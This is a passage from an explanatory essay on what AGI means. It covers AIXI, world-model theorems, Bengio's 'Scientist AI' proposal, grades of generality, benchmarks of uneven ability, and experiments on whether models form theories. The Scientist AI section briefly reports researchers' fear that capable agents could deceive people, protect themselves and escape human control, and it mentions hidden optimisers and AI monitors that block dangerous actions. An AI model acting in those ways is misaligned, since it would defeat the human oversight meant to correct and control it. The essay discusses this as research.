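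Unlike many simpler agents, AIXI plans ahead. One of Legg and Hutter's test environments is a playground slide. Resting at the bottom earns a little at every step, while climbing earns nothing until the slide down, which earns 16 times as much as resting would at that step. An agent that looks only one step ahead rests forever and collects a total of 1/16. One that looks two steps ahead climbs again after every slide and collects 1/3. AIXI also explores without a separate instruction. It tries an unfamiliar action when what it might learn is likely to raise its later rewards by more than the reward it gives up.

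Nobody can build AIXI because no program can calculate K for every environment, which is also why nobody can run Solomonoff induction. Even if a program could, the planning would be infeasible. With ten possible actions and ten possible observations at each step, the next 20 steps could go 10⁴⁰ ways. Researchers have written programs that approximate AIXI and improve with more computing power, but the brute-force versions need enormous increases for modest gains.

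AIXI also can't model itself as part of the world. It considers only computable environments, and AIXI itself isn't computable, so it can't consider a world that contains another AIXI. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) identifies this as a failure to model embedded agents, which are part of the world they act on. Every real agent is embedded, so people can switch it off, copy it or predict what it will do.

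The choice of reference machine is a bigger problem for AIXI than for a pure predictor. A predictor with bad starting weights sees the data anyway, so it makes a limited number of extra mistakes, but an agent may never collect the data that would correct its weights. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, construct a machine on which AIXI initially assigns high probability to getting zero reward forever if it departs from a certain routine. As long as the routine gives reasonably high reward, AIXI follows it and never discovers that this belief is false. If the routine is to guess a sequence of bits and gets only one in three right, AIXI does worse than random guessing.

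They also prove that for any computable behaviour, including doing nothing, there is a reference machine on which it scores almost as high as AIXI. They conclude that AIXI is the best agent only relative to a choice of machine. Requiring a natural machine would help, but nobody has a satisfactory account of what "natural" means. Forcing the agent to explore more would also help, but it would have to take actions that it expected to be extremely harmful or dangerous. In practice, anyone comparing an AI system with people has to choose tasks and weights, and defend the choice on other grounds.

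### Why each ability needs the other

AIXI predicts in order to act, and Richens and colleagues prove that less perfect agents have to do something similar. They show that any agent that can achieve many different goals, each made up of a sequence of sub-goals, must contain a world model, meaning information about how likely each action is to have each result. An observer can extract this model just by giving the agent choices.

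Suppose a robot's gripper picks up a cup on 70 per cent of attempts. The observer offers the robot two ways to succeed. It can press the left button and then pick up the cup on at most *k* of 100 attempts, or press the right button and then pick it up on more than *k*. Chance decides each attempt, so a competent robot chooses the button for the likelier result, pressing right when *k* is below about 70 and left when *k* is above that. The value of *k* at which it switches shows the success rate that its behaviour implies for the gripper.

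The estimate improves as the agent becomes more reliable and can achieve longer goals. If the agent succeeds at least 90 per cent as often as the best possible agent on goals of up to 1,000 sub-goals, the observer can recover the 70 per cent figure to within about two percentage points. However, agents that optimise only for the next step can act perfectly without containing such a model.

Richens and colleagues present this as an answer to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour needs no internal representation of it. The proof assumes that the world is finite and has fixed rules, and that the agent can observe all of it and get from any state to any other. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to partly hidden worlds and to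 agents that randomise their choices. The theorem doesn't show that good steering requires explanations, though. The recovered model is a table of probabilities, more like the ancient astronomers' tables than Newton's laws, and it can be badly wrong about rare events.

Forming theories depends in turn on experiments and observations that somebody has to plan. General relativity implied that starlight passing the edge of the sun would bend by 1.75 arcseconds, twice the Newtonian figure. To test this during the eclipse of 1919, British astronomers shipped telescopes to Brazil and to an island off West Africa. The main telescope in Brazil lost focus, so the observers relied on a smaller one they had also brought. They stayed until July to photograph the same stars when the sun was no longer near them. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even pure thought involves steering, since a thinker has to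 choose what to think about and in what order.

### Scientist AI

Some researchers want to build AI that can form theories but not manipulate reality. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and co-authors fear that highly capable agents could deceive people, protect themselves and escape human control. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without pursuing goals in it. One part would generate theories to account for data, and another would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. The system could help human scientists. It could also check the actions that other AI systems propose and block the dangerous ones.

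They argue that such a system could design experiments without being an agent, because good probabilities already show which experiments are worth doing. Suppose two theories are equally likely to be true. If both predict the same result for an experiment, running it won't help decide between them. If one theory gives a positive result a 90 per cent chance and the other gives it 10 per cent, the experiment yields on average 0.53 bits of the one bit of information needed to determine which theory is true. The system could rank possible experiments this way and leave people to carry them out.

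*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes how to train the predictor. Ordinary language models learn to continue human text and may pick up human drives in the process. Most of the predictor's training data would instead take the form "this person wrote X on this date", and the predictor would have to estimate separately whether X is true. Training would never reward it for what happens after people use its answers. Any agency the system needed would be in ordinary code around the predictor, where people could inspect it.

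They also prove that the chance of training producing a dangerous predictor is at most *C* × *R*, where *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised ones at any given level of error, and *C* is the most by which training could multiply that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million. They argue that both numbers are small but have not measured either for a real system. They specify what the conversion of the training data must achieve but do not supply a finished method, and their proof does not cover the safety of agents built on top of the predictor.

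Yudkowsky and Soares reject the idea of a trustworthy superintelligence that only predicts, because superhuman prediction itself takes planning. Scientist AI has a reasonable answer for laboratory work. The predictor aims for the best estimate from a fixed set of data, and people or the surrounding code can collect more. This might be slow, but it keeps the planning visible.

The planning involved in thought is harder to move outside the system. In the 2026 design, a trained component called the Explainer proposes which statements to consider on the way to an answer. This is a kind of steering, but towards accuracy rather than any state of the outside world. The disagreement is largely about whether a very capable search for good explanations would develop aims beyond accuracy. Bengio and colleagues expect it would not, because training never rewards such aims, but they concede that a hidden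 optimiser inside the network remains a concern.

Publishing a prediction can also change the outcome. If a trusted system predicts that a bank will fail, customers may withdraw their money and make it fail, but a prediction that the bank will survive might also have come true. When several predictions would each fulfil themselves, the surrounding code in the 2026 design chooses among them by explicit rules, so the code is steering the outcome even if the predictor is not. The predictor alone could therefore never be an AGI in the present sense, but the predictor and its surrounding code together might be.

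### Is a body required?

None of these accounts of steering mentions a body. Legg and Hutter's measure allows any sensors and any means of action. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in the 1970s that genuine intelligence requires a body. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, replies that developers can give AI agents senses and motors, so the lack of a body need not limit them. Bennett (2022), in *Computable Artificial General Intelligence*, objects to treating the mind as separate from the world it sends commands to, and argues that this separation causes AIXI's dependence on the choice of machine. Bennett treats thinking as something that happens in the world, as when a person works out a sum with pen and paper.

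Even if Dreyfus was right that understanding depends on bodily experience, the definition needs no clause about bodies. A system without the necessary experience would form worse theories or fail to get results, so it would not qualify. A body could also take many forms besides a single humanoid robot. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) describes physical intelligence as acting across many tasks and kinds of body, and *From AGI to ASI* suggests that one system might control a swarm of machines. Even a system with a body would need time and energy to build things, and its experiments on living things would run at the pace of biological processes unless a good enough simulation could replace them.

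Acting through software and people therefore seems to be enough in principle, but it depends on other people's skill and consent. A system that talks a householder through mending a burst pipe will usually do worse than a plumber in the house. The system could hire a plumber, but so could anybody with the money, so the repair would be little evidence of the system's own ability. A fair comparison with humans would give both sides the same budget, time and freedom to hire help.

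## How does such a system differ from narrow AI?

Some programs already surpass humans at predicting or steering outcomes, but each does so in a single domain. Stockfish chooses chess moves, but it can't play draughts or explain to a beginner why a move is strong. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence, more accurately than decades of human effort had managed. It doesn't decide which protein is worth studying or what to do with the shape.

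GraphCast, also from Google DeepMind, predicts the state of the Earth's atmosphere six hours from now, given its state now and six hours ago. Feeding the output back in extends the forecast to ten days. According to Shalyt and colleagues, systems like this often beat conventional programs that solve the equations of fluid motion. But GraphCast would be useless for forecasting the weather on Mars, because it learned from records of the weather on Earth. The equations used in conventional models also hold on Mars, so scientists have adapted those models by changing the gravity, the sunlight and the composition of the air.

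### Why a collection of narrow systems is not general

Suppose a city's health department has all three programs, and dozens of people fall ill after a storm. GraphCast could forecast the next heavy rain and AlphaFold could predict the shape of a bacterial toxin, but neither would detect the outbreak. Somebody has to notice that cases are rising, suspect the drinking water, and work out what else would be true if the suspicion were right, such as that the patients live along the same water main. Somebody also has to turn parts of the problem into inputs that one of the programs accepts, and recognise that the department needs another tool to find a cracked pipe because none of the three can do it.

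Adding more programs to the bundle would help only with the kinds of problems someone had foreseen. A simple dispatcher that sent chess positions to Stockfish and amino-acid sequences to AlphaFold would make the bundle more convenient but no broader. MIRI's hypothetical "Kludge AI" has the same weakness. The work these programs leave undone involves both abilities in the definition of AGI. Suspecting the water means forming a small theory, and choosing and using the right tools is a form of steering.

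Shalyt and colleagues suggest that one AI system could use others as tools. A language-model agent can already run specialised programs. Such a combination might be general, but most of its breadth would come from the language model, while the narrow programs would make it more accurate on particular steps.

### From laws to predictions

Human physicists moved roughly from finding patterns to finding laws, and then principles. Ancient astronomers knew that 235 lunar months last within about two hours of 19 years, so they could predict the moon's phases without any law of motion. According to Shalyt and colleagues, prominent AI work in physics has gone the other way, from programs that searched for explicit laws, such as BACON and later Eureqa and SINDy, to systems that only predict, such as AlphaFold and GraphCast.

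Researchers use neural networks largely for practical reasons. Where data and computing power are plentiful, a network often predicts better or with fewer resources than a theory worked out by people. The drawback is that its failures are harder to diagnose. Shalyt and colleagues take up the philosopher Mario Bunge's complaint that a theory linking only inputs to outputs has no "conceptual handles". When Mercury's orbit departed from Newtonian predictions, astronomers could ask whether the fault lay in an unseen planet, the law of gravity or the measurements. When a neural network's forecast is wrong, engineers can retrain it, but the error doesn't point to any particular false assumption.

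Shalyt and colleagues attach several caveats. They don't regard the trend as a universal law of AI for science, and they attribute it to human incentives. Work on explicit laws continues, and language models have recently helped to find formulas for scattering amplitudes, which determine the probabilities of a particle collision's possible outcomes. The human history is also untidy, since Ptolemy thought his circles followed from a principle, the perfection of circular motion, and James Clerk Maxwell reached his theory of electromagnetism using imaginary vortices that physicists later discarded. Some subjects may have no compact laws, though nobody knows whether protein folding is one of them.

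Their evidence is a selection of prominent examples, so it reflects which systems succeed and attract attention more than what AI can do. A predictor might also contain regularities that nobody has extracted, and Shalyt and colleagues allow that each specialised system may already have some intuition of the physics in its domain. Still, the trend helps explain why such systems stay narrow. An explicit law can be applied to new cases, such as the weather on Mars. Shalyt and colleagues cite work in which networks with known laws built in learned from less data and performed better on unfamiliar cases, though people had to supply the laws.

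### Grades of generality

Many systems are possible between Stockfish and a fully general one. The best-known scale for them is the grid in *Levels of AGI* (Morris et al., 2023), which rates performance and breadth separately. "Emerging" systems perform about as well as an unskilled person. "Competent", "expert" and "virtuoso" systems reach the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults, and "superhuman" ones outperform everybody. A system's breadth is either narrow or general, where general means able to handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. *Levels of AGI* classes Deep Blue and AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, as virtuoso narrow systems. *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024) describes AlphaGo as "not competent at anything else". The chatbots of the time were classed as emerging general systems, and no system was placed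 at a higher general level.

Two grades of breadth are too few for many systems. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) adds a "broad" column in between, for systems that are expert at some skills and weaker at general tasks, such as language models adapted for medicine. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, treat generality as a matter of degree and define five grades above zero:

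| Grade | What the system can handle | Their examples |
|---|---|---|
| G.1 | One task, with no transfer even to closely related ones | AlphaGo |
| G.2 | A group of closely related tasks | Waymo's driverless cars |
| G.3 | Several domains that need different cognitive abilities | ChatGPT-3.5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| G.4 | Most domains of human cognitive work | None |
| G.5 | Every cognitive task that humans can do | None |

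Some researchers grade an agent's effect on its surroundings separately from its generality. A Waymo car is less general than ChatGPT-3.5 but ranks two grades higher for effect, because it moves through real traffic while the chatbot can act only through its users. An AGI as defined here would need to rank high on both scales.

Stockfish and GraphCast belong at G.1. Today's leading language models are at least at G.3, and there is a good case for G.4, which requires a system to operate successfully in most cognitive domains but not to excel. These models are harder to place on Morris and colleagues' grid. "Emerging" no longer fits models that outdo most professionals at some kinds of mathematics and programming, but the same models can do worse than an unskilled person on simple visual tasks. The grid rates a general system by its performance on most tasks, so the system's level depends on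 which tasks are on the list. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* warns that whoever claims to have built an AGI usually chooses that list, and can lengthen or shorten it afterwards.

### Uneven ability

Researchers call this mixture of strengths and weaknesses a "jagged frontier". To measure the weak spots, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, gave 18 models 544 questions that most people would find easy. One question shows coffee mugs and asks how many at the front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions come in groups of four close variants, and the models answered them repeatedly.

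On single attempts, the five best models were right 96 to 98 per cent of the time. When they had to succeed consistently across repeated runs and the variants, their average fell to 85.8 per cent. The gap between what a model got right at least once and what it got right every time ranged from 7.6 percentage points for the best model to 80.1 for the worst. Most of these failures therefore occurred because the models used an ability they had unreliably.

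The exam exaggerates how often models fail at ordinary questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept a question as the seed of a family only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. They chose the seeds in May and June 2026, and Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports significant progress since then. People also make occasional mistakes on questions that most people can answer, but the models' errors were concentrated in visual perception, which accounted for 73 per cent of wrong answers. Giving models more time to reason helped far less there than it did with text and symbols, perhaps because a model that has misread a picture reasons carefully from the wrong starting point.

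Training probably explains much of the unevenness in models' abilities. Pretraining supplies vast amounts of text, and reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding. Neither gives a model much practice at looking closely at everyday objects such as coffee mugs.

Small error rates matter more when a system acts over many steps. If each step of a 20-step task has a 97 per cent chance of going right, independently of the others, all 20 go right only 54 per cent of the time, unless the agent catches its own mistakes. ShellBench tests this with multi-step personal tasks involving emails, calendars and receipts, while Humanity's First Exam uses only single-turn questions. The highest-scoring model on ShellBench, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all three identical runs on fewer than half of the tasks, according to UA.News' *AI agents failed more than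 a third of everyday task attempts*.

An average can hide such gaps. A system at the 99th percentile on nine of Burnell and colleagues' ten faculties and the 20th on the other would average 91, yet four in five people would beat it at that basic faculty. A model may also pass a broad task by using a strength to make up for a weakness, so *A Definition of AGI* tests narrow abilities such as induction and spatial scanning separately.

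A system can have some gaps in ability and still qualify as AGI, just as a great physicist may be unable to recognise faces. Under the two-ability definition, a gap matters if it stops the system from forming theories or getting results in some domain. A model that miscounts mugs can perhaps work around this by writing a program to count them, but one that regularly misreads laboratory instruments can't be trusted to run its own experiments.

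### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

Human ability is uneven too. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that humans are not general at all and that AI researchers should stop aiming for generality. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, is a co-author.

Goldfeder and colleagues begin with Moravec's paradox, the observation that walking and seeing are easy for people and hard for computers, while chess is the reverse. Evolution made humans good at what they needed to survive, and people then mistook that range of skills for generality. Magnus Carlsen may be the greatest human chess player ever, but programs that are not particularly difficult to write play far better. The researchers conclude that Carlsen is good at chess only compared with other humans, who are bad at it.

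Hassabis and the entrepreneur Elon Musk objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They argued that the brain is general in the way a Turing machine is, because it could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real people have limited time, memory and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. For example, a person could in principle carry out a chess program's instructions with pencil and paper. But if the program examined a million positions a second and the person took a minute over each, one second of the program's search would take the person almost two years without sleep.

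Goldfeder and colleagues require that a definition of AGI be feasible, consistent and possible to assess, and find that the popular ones fail. Definitions based on human abilities are inconsistent because, under these definitions, humans count as general even though they are specialised. OpenAI's definition, which refers to most economically valuable work, is impossible to assess because the list of tasks keeps growing. Legg and Hutter's measure covers all computable environments, and Goldfeder and colleagues consider strong performance on so many tasks infeasible.

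Goldfeder and colleagues rely on the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that no method beats any other when averaged over every possible problem. For example, after three heads in a row, one method predicts heads and another predicts tails. For every sequence that continues with heads, there is one that continues with tails, so the two methods do equally well across all of them. They add that a system with finite energy must spread it more thinly as it takes on more tasks. They point out that AlphaFold succeeded by concentrating on one task, and expect that a system asked to fold both proteins and laundry would do worse than a specialist at each.

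The theorem is weaker support than it seems because it counts all possible problems equally, and nearly all of them have no pattern to learn. Legg and Hutter's measure gives more weight to simpler environments, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. The argument from energy works for unrelated tasks, but many tasks share skills. Learning to read, for example, makes a person better at law, cookery and chemistry. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that training on several tasks can help when the tasks share structure, though it can do harm when they compete. Breadth can also produce results that a specialist might miss. Shalyt and colleagues note that the OpenAI model that disproved a well-known geometric conjecture of Paul Erdős in 2026 combined techniques from two fields of mathematics.

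Goldfeder and colleagues propose "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence" in place of AGI. Such a system could adapt to exceed humans at any task they can do, and to perform useful tasks beyond human reach. They would measure it by how fast it learns new tasks, and they expect self-supervised learning (learning from the structure of unlabelled data) and world models to help. They don't define "useful". Learning speed is also an incomplete measure, since one system might reach a mediocre level in an hour and stop improving, while another might take a month but surpass every human.

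Most of this is compatible with defining AGI by theory and action. That definition requires a system to surpass humans but doesn't assume that humans are general. If people are as specialised as Goldfeder and colleagues believe, surpassing them is easier than it seems in many domains. Adapting to an unfamiliar task also involves much of what the definition requires, because the system has to figure out how the task works and then get results. The proposal shifts the emphasis from what a system can already do to how quickly it can learn, which is close to Wang's view that generality requires only potential.

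Goldfeder and colleagues want to build many specialists, joined by deliberate engineering where necessary, whereas an AGI is a single system, although it may contain specialised parts. How much these aims differ depends on who or what makes the specialists. A system that could make itself an expert on proteins one week and on laundry the next would be general in the present sense, even if it forgot what it had learned about proteins. If human engineers had to design and train each specialist, the engineers would supply the generality, as the staff do in the health department with its three programs.

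## Do present systems form theories in controlled tests?

A language model that states Newton's law of gravitation may have read it rather than worked it out. To rule this out, researchers test models on theories that the researchers know but the models could not have learned. Some train models only on old texts, and others invent worlds with their own laws, disguise episodes from the history of science, or have agents work out the rules of unfamiliar games.

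### Historical cutoffs

At an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Hassabis put forward his "Einstein test", in which a system trained only on what people knew in 1911 would have to arrive at general relativity. According to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*, he said that a system that managed this would be an AGI.

The 1911 cutoff leaves the model many of the ideas and observations behind general relativity. Einstein had published special relativity in 1905. In 1907 he realised that someone in a closed, falling lift would feel weightless, so gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable. In 1911 he predicted that the sun would bend starlight, though by only half the correct amount. Astronomers had known about the discrepancy in Mercury's orbit for half a century, and mathematicians had already worked out the geometry of curved spaces. Einstein still needed four more years,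 and mathematical help from his friend Marcel Grossmann, to complete the theory.

The computer scientist David Harel and four colleagues propose a stricter version that isn't tied to relativity. The system's makers would first submit its design. A committee of experts would then choose a historical breakthrough and assemble everything known before it. The committee would tell the system which problems scientists faced at the time, without hinting at the solution. The system could ask for experiments, and a team of people would supply any results that scientists of the period could have obtained. To pass, the system would have to produce a theory formally equivalent to the historical one, or a better one. Harel and colleagues leave open how many breakthroughs a system would have to reproduce.

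Allowing experiments is an improvement, because a system with only a fixed body of text can't check a guess that nobody at the time thought to check.

Elon Musk objected that Hassabis's test sets the bar for AGI too high, because a system able to pass it would be a superintelligence. Failing the test does prove little, since almost every physicist alive in 1911 would have failed too. But if an AGI has to form better theories than the best human experts, Einstein is a fair standard. Passing also wouldn't make a system a superintelligence, because it might still be poor at chemistry or negotiation.

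Michael Hla, an independent researcher, tried an even earlier cutoff. His model, Machina Mirabilis, has 3.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) and was trained on about 22 billion tokens (words or word fragments) of text from before 1900. Hla wanted to see whether it would come up with quantum mechanics and both theories of relativity. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), an article in China's Science and Technology Daily, describes the results. Hla gave the model descriptions of phenomena such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, and Einstein's thought experiment about the lift. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta, but it mostly failed, producing plausible sentences in the style of old physics books.

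The remark about pulses is weaker evidence than it seems. Newton had already proposed that light consists of particles, so the idea was available in the training text. Einstein's explanation of the photoelectric effect also needed a specific rule, that the energy of each quantum is proportional to the light's frequency. The thought experiment about the lift dates from after the cutoff, so Hla was giving the model a large hint towards general relativity, but the model still didn't arrive at the theory.

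The best-known historical model is Talkie, which Levine, Duvenaud and Radford describe in *Introducing talkie* (2026). It has 13 billion parameters, and they trained it on 260 billion tokens of English books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and case law from before 1931. As of September 2026, it was still one of the largest models of its kind, according to *Time Machine Experiments* (2026).

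Talkie can't take the Einstein test, because its training text includes 15 years of writing about general relativity. Levine and colleagues suggest later targets instead, such as Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers and the 1942 patent for xerography, the process behind photocopiers. They have published results only for simpler tests. In one, they measured the probability the model assigned to nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events. It assigned lower probabilities to descriptions of events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, after which the probabilities levelled off.

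They also tested whether models trained on pre-1931 text could learn to program. They showed each model a few example Python programs and gave it 100 attempts at each new problem. The models did far worse than ones trained on the web, though larger models did slightly better than smaller ones. Every correct answer was either a single line or a small change to one of the examples. The most impressive was a decoder for a cipher that shifts each letter by five places. The prompt contained the encoder, and the model changed a plus sign to a minus sign. That suggests some grasp of how to undo an operation, but much less than a theory of computing.

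The novelist Robin Sloan tested Talkie on a discovery between a cipher and relativity in difficulty. In the late 1930s, Claude Shannon showed that George Boole's logic, in which every statement is true or false, could describe electrical circuits made of switches. Two switches in a row act like "and", because current flows only if both are closed, while two side by side act like "or". In *Talkie and Claude (no, the other one)*, Sloan (2026) asked Talkie whether circuits might correspond to Boole's logic. The question nearly stated the answer, yet Talkie replied, "I think not." The idea was within reach at the time, since Peirce had described it in a letter in 1886. Sloan concedes that the test was unfair to Talkie, which has no training in reasoning at length, and suggests that connections like Shannon's are a more realistic goal for language models than relativity.

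### Leaks and the size of historical models

If a historical model did produce a later theory, the testers would have to show that its training text didn't describe that theory, which is difficult. Levine and colleagues filtered Talkie's training text for anachronisms, but the model can still give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. An earlier, smaller version could name laws that Franklin D. Roosevelt signed as president. Modern text gets in through wrongly dated documents and through introductions and footnotes that editors added to old books. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) notes that a journal that started before 1913 may also be catalogued under its starting date, so later volumes pass the filter.

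Later training can also introduce modern influences. Levine and colleagues used a modern language model to grade Talkie's answers and another to hold practice conversations with it. They drew most of the material from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias, but after training the smaller version still answered in the style of modern list articles. A few leaked sentences about curved space-time could ruin a physics test, though a few about the war would hardly matter.

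Asking a modern model to pretend that the year is 1911 doesn't avoid the problem, because its training data still covers later events. Modern models do have the advantage of containing far more information about the past than the historical models. On the benchmark in *Chronologic* (2026), the conversational version of Talkie scored 22.6 on knowledge questions, against 98.2 for Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash.

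The gap comes largely from the amount of training text. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens in 2024, almost 700 times as much text as Hla had and nearly 60 times as much as Talkie's makers had. Old text is also lower in quality because software has to transcribe it from scanned pages. In experiments by Levine and colleagues, a model trained on such transcriptions learned 30 per cent as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70 per cent.

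Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of text from before 1931, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022. A 1911 cutoff would leave fewer. A model of that class couldn't do original physics even with modern textbooks in its training data, so its failure to find general relativity would be almost no evidence about today's leading systems. Researchers might make up some of the shortfall with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems from the period, because a program can check the answers without revealing later physics. So far, the failures of Machina Mirabilis and Talkie support what few people doubted, that small language models don't produce major theories unaided.

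### Orbits without a law of gravity

In a simulated world, researchers can control all the data a model receives and generate as much of it as they like. Keyon Vafa, Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues used one in 2025 to test whether a model that predicts orbits well has learned Newton's law. They trained a transformer, the type of neural network used in language models, on simulated planets moving under Newtonian gravity. The model received only the planets' positions over time, and learned to predict the next ones accurately.

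Kepler could predict orbits without any concept of force, so the model's accurate predictions didn't show whether it was using Newton's law. Vafa and colleagues therefore trained the model a little further to output the force on a planet, which should have been easy if it was already using the law internally. They then used a program to search for a formula that fit the forces the model gave. The program found odd formulas that varied from one sample of planetary systems to another, rather than Newton's law.

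The July 2026 follow-up had much the same outcome. According to 张, Mullainathan and colleagues gave an orbital-mechanics model several imaginary planetary systems, all obeying Newton's laws, hoping it would arrive at universal gravitation. It produced a different law for each system, each with its own errors.

A wrong law can predict well. With suitable units, Newton's force at distance *r* is 1/*r*². For distances between 0.9 and 1.1, the formula 3 − 2*r* gives almost the same values, within about 3 per cent. A model trained only on planets in that range would lose little accuracy by using it. At a distance of 2, however, the true force is 0.25, while the formula gives −1, so gravity would push the planet away. A system with planets at other distances would need a different formula.

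These experiments are the most direct evidence for Deutsch's view that better prediction doesn't by itself lead to an explanation. A defender of the predictive account can reply that Newton's law is still the shortest description of the data, and that this network's training stopped at a longer one that was accurate enough. The experiments can't rule this out. The probe may also miss a law that the network represents in an unfamiliar form, although a network that could use such a law should have given consistent forces.

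These results are also weaker evidence about language models than about networks trained only on positions. Unlike those networks, a language-model agent can write down an equation, notice that it has two laws where one would do, and run a program to compare them. Mullainathan still thinks current systems can't infer general world models from sparse data, and suggests judging them by the simplicity and scope of their theories as well as the accuracy of their predictions.

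### Invented physics

Language models have read too much physics for a test based on Newtonian orbits, so *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (Zhang, 2026) tests them in three worlds with different laws. In one, force equals mass times velocity (*F* = *mv*) instead of mass times acceleration, so a cart moves at a steady speed while someone pushes it and stops the moment they let go. Another world follows Aristotle's mechanics. The third, Decay World, has invented laws in four areas of physics.

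The models received 10 to 12 descriptions of what happens in a world, written in everyday language without modern physics terms. They had to, in order, infer rules from these descriptions, restate the rules precisely enough for somebody else to apply, predict numerical results in new situations, and review their own work for mistakes. Each stage took place in a fresh session, so a model could see only the text it had written earlier. Two language models judged the answers, and a person decided when the judges disagreed substantially.

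A run passed only if it passed every required stage. Together, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 6 of 15 runs in the *F* = *mv* world, 6 of 15 in Aristotle's world and none of 15 in Decay World.

The models' errors in Decay World are more informative than the totals. They almost never got the direction of a change wrong, but they often got its size wrong because they slipped back into ordinary physics. The equivalent mistake in the *F* = *mv* world would be to say that pushing a cart from rest twice as hard over the same distance multiplies its final speed by about 1.41, the square root of 2. That is correct in ordinary physics, but in the invented world the speed doubles. Someone who says only that the cart goes faster is right in both worlds, so a qualitative test wouldn't show which theory they were using.

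The models had therefore identified the new regularities but couldn't keep the old ones out of their calculations. Many students who have learned Newton's laws similarly still expect a moving object to stop when nothing pushes it, as Aristotle would have. But physicists who develop a new theory have to work consistently within its assumptions and notice when they haven't. In every world, when a run contained an earlier mistake, the model's review found none at least two-thirds of the time.

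Fifteen runs per world is a small sample, and requiring a model to pass every stage lowers the overall pass rates. If a model had an independent 75 per cent chance of passing each of three stages, it would pass all three only 42 per cent of the time, close to the 40 per cent that Zhang found in the first two worlds. Newer models have since replaced all three that were tested. But the results show that a system can infer part of an unfamiliar theory and still fail to use it reliably.

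### Named and disguised episodes

An invented world tests whether a model can build a theory from observations. Scientists also have to judge which of two theories is better, often before the evidence settles it. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (October 2026) includes a small test of this judgement with an open-weight language model of 20 billion parameters.

The testers gave the model two responses to each scientific puzzle, and it had to pick the one that reinterpreted existing theory. One puzzle was that distant exploding stars looked fainter than expected in 1998. Either the expansion of the universe was speeding up, which physicists attribute to dark energy, or grey dust was dimming the light. Another was a metal alloy whose atoms were arranged with a symmetry that crystals supposedly couldn't have. It turned out to be a new kind of solid, a quasicrystal, although the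 chemist Linus Pauling insisted that it was several ordinary crystals grown together. The third historical case was a choice between relativity and Hendrik Lorentz's theory of the aether, the medium that supposedly carried light. The testers made up two more cases as controls.

The model received each case with its real names, then with every name replaced, and then with the names replaced and the statistics removed. It answered each version 12 times, and guessing would have been right half the time.

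| Case | Named | Disguised | Disguised, without statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark energy or grey dust | 67% | 42% | 50% |
| Relativity or the aether | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Quasicrystals or ordinary crystals | 100% | 50% | 42% |
| Two made-up cases | 83% | 25% | 38% |
| **All 60 trials** | **87%** | **48%** | **53%** |

*Null Controls* attributes the difference to memory. On this reading, the model could tell which idea won when it recognised the episode but couldn't judge the ideas themselves. It could still recognise the disguised relativity episode because the theory's characteristic formula, (1 − *v*²)^(−1/2), is identifiable even with renamed variables.

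The made-up cases don't fit this explanation very well. The model can't have read how they turned out, yet it got 83 per cent of them right with names and 25 per cent without. The names must have helped in some way besides reminding it of history. A reader who knows that a quantity is a speed or a mass can reason about it in ways that are impossible for a quantity called *q7*, so a physicist might also do worse on the disguised version. Chance is also unlikely to explain a score as low as 25 per cent (6 out of 24), so the model may have been following a misleading cue.

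The overall 48 per cent therefore combines one case that the model always got right with four that it got right only 17 times out of 48 in total. The test shows that answers about well-known discoveries are poor evidence of scientific judgement. But it covered only one small model and five cases, so it can't show that language models in general lack that judgement.

The same work also tested proposals for new theories. A model had to find a term missing from an equation, and the right answer was a wave, sin 3*x*. In three runs it proposed several other waves, including sin 3.7*x* and sin π*x*, but never the right one. An automatic test of the proposals worked much better. When the testers entered sin 3*x* themselves, it accounted for 97 per cent of the missing pattern, against 68 per cent for sin 2.9*x*. Finding the right idea was therefore harder than judging it, whereas Shalyt and colleagues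 hold that ideas are easy to come by and good judgement is scarce. The difference probably reflects how simple the problem was. A program could score any guess immediately, and an agent allowed to run its own calculations could have measured the wave's frequency instead of guessing it.

### Theories from the scientific literature

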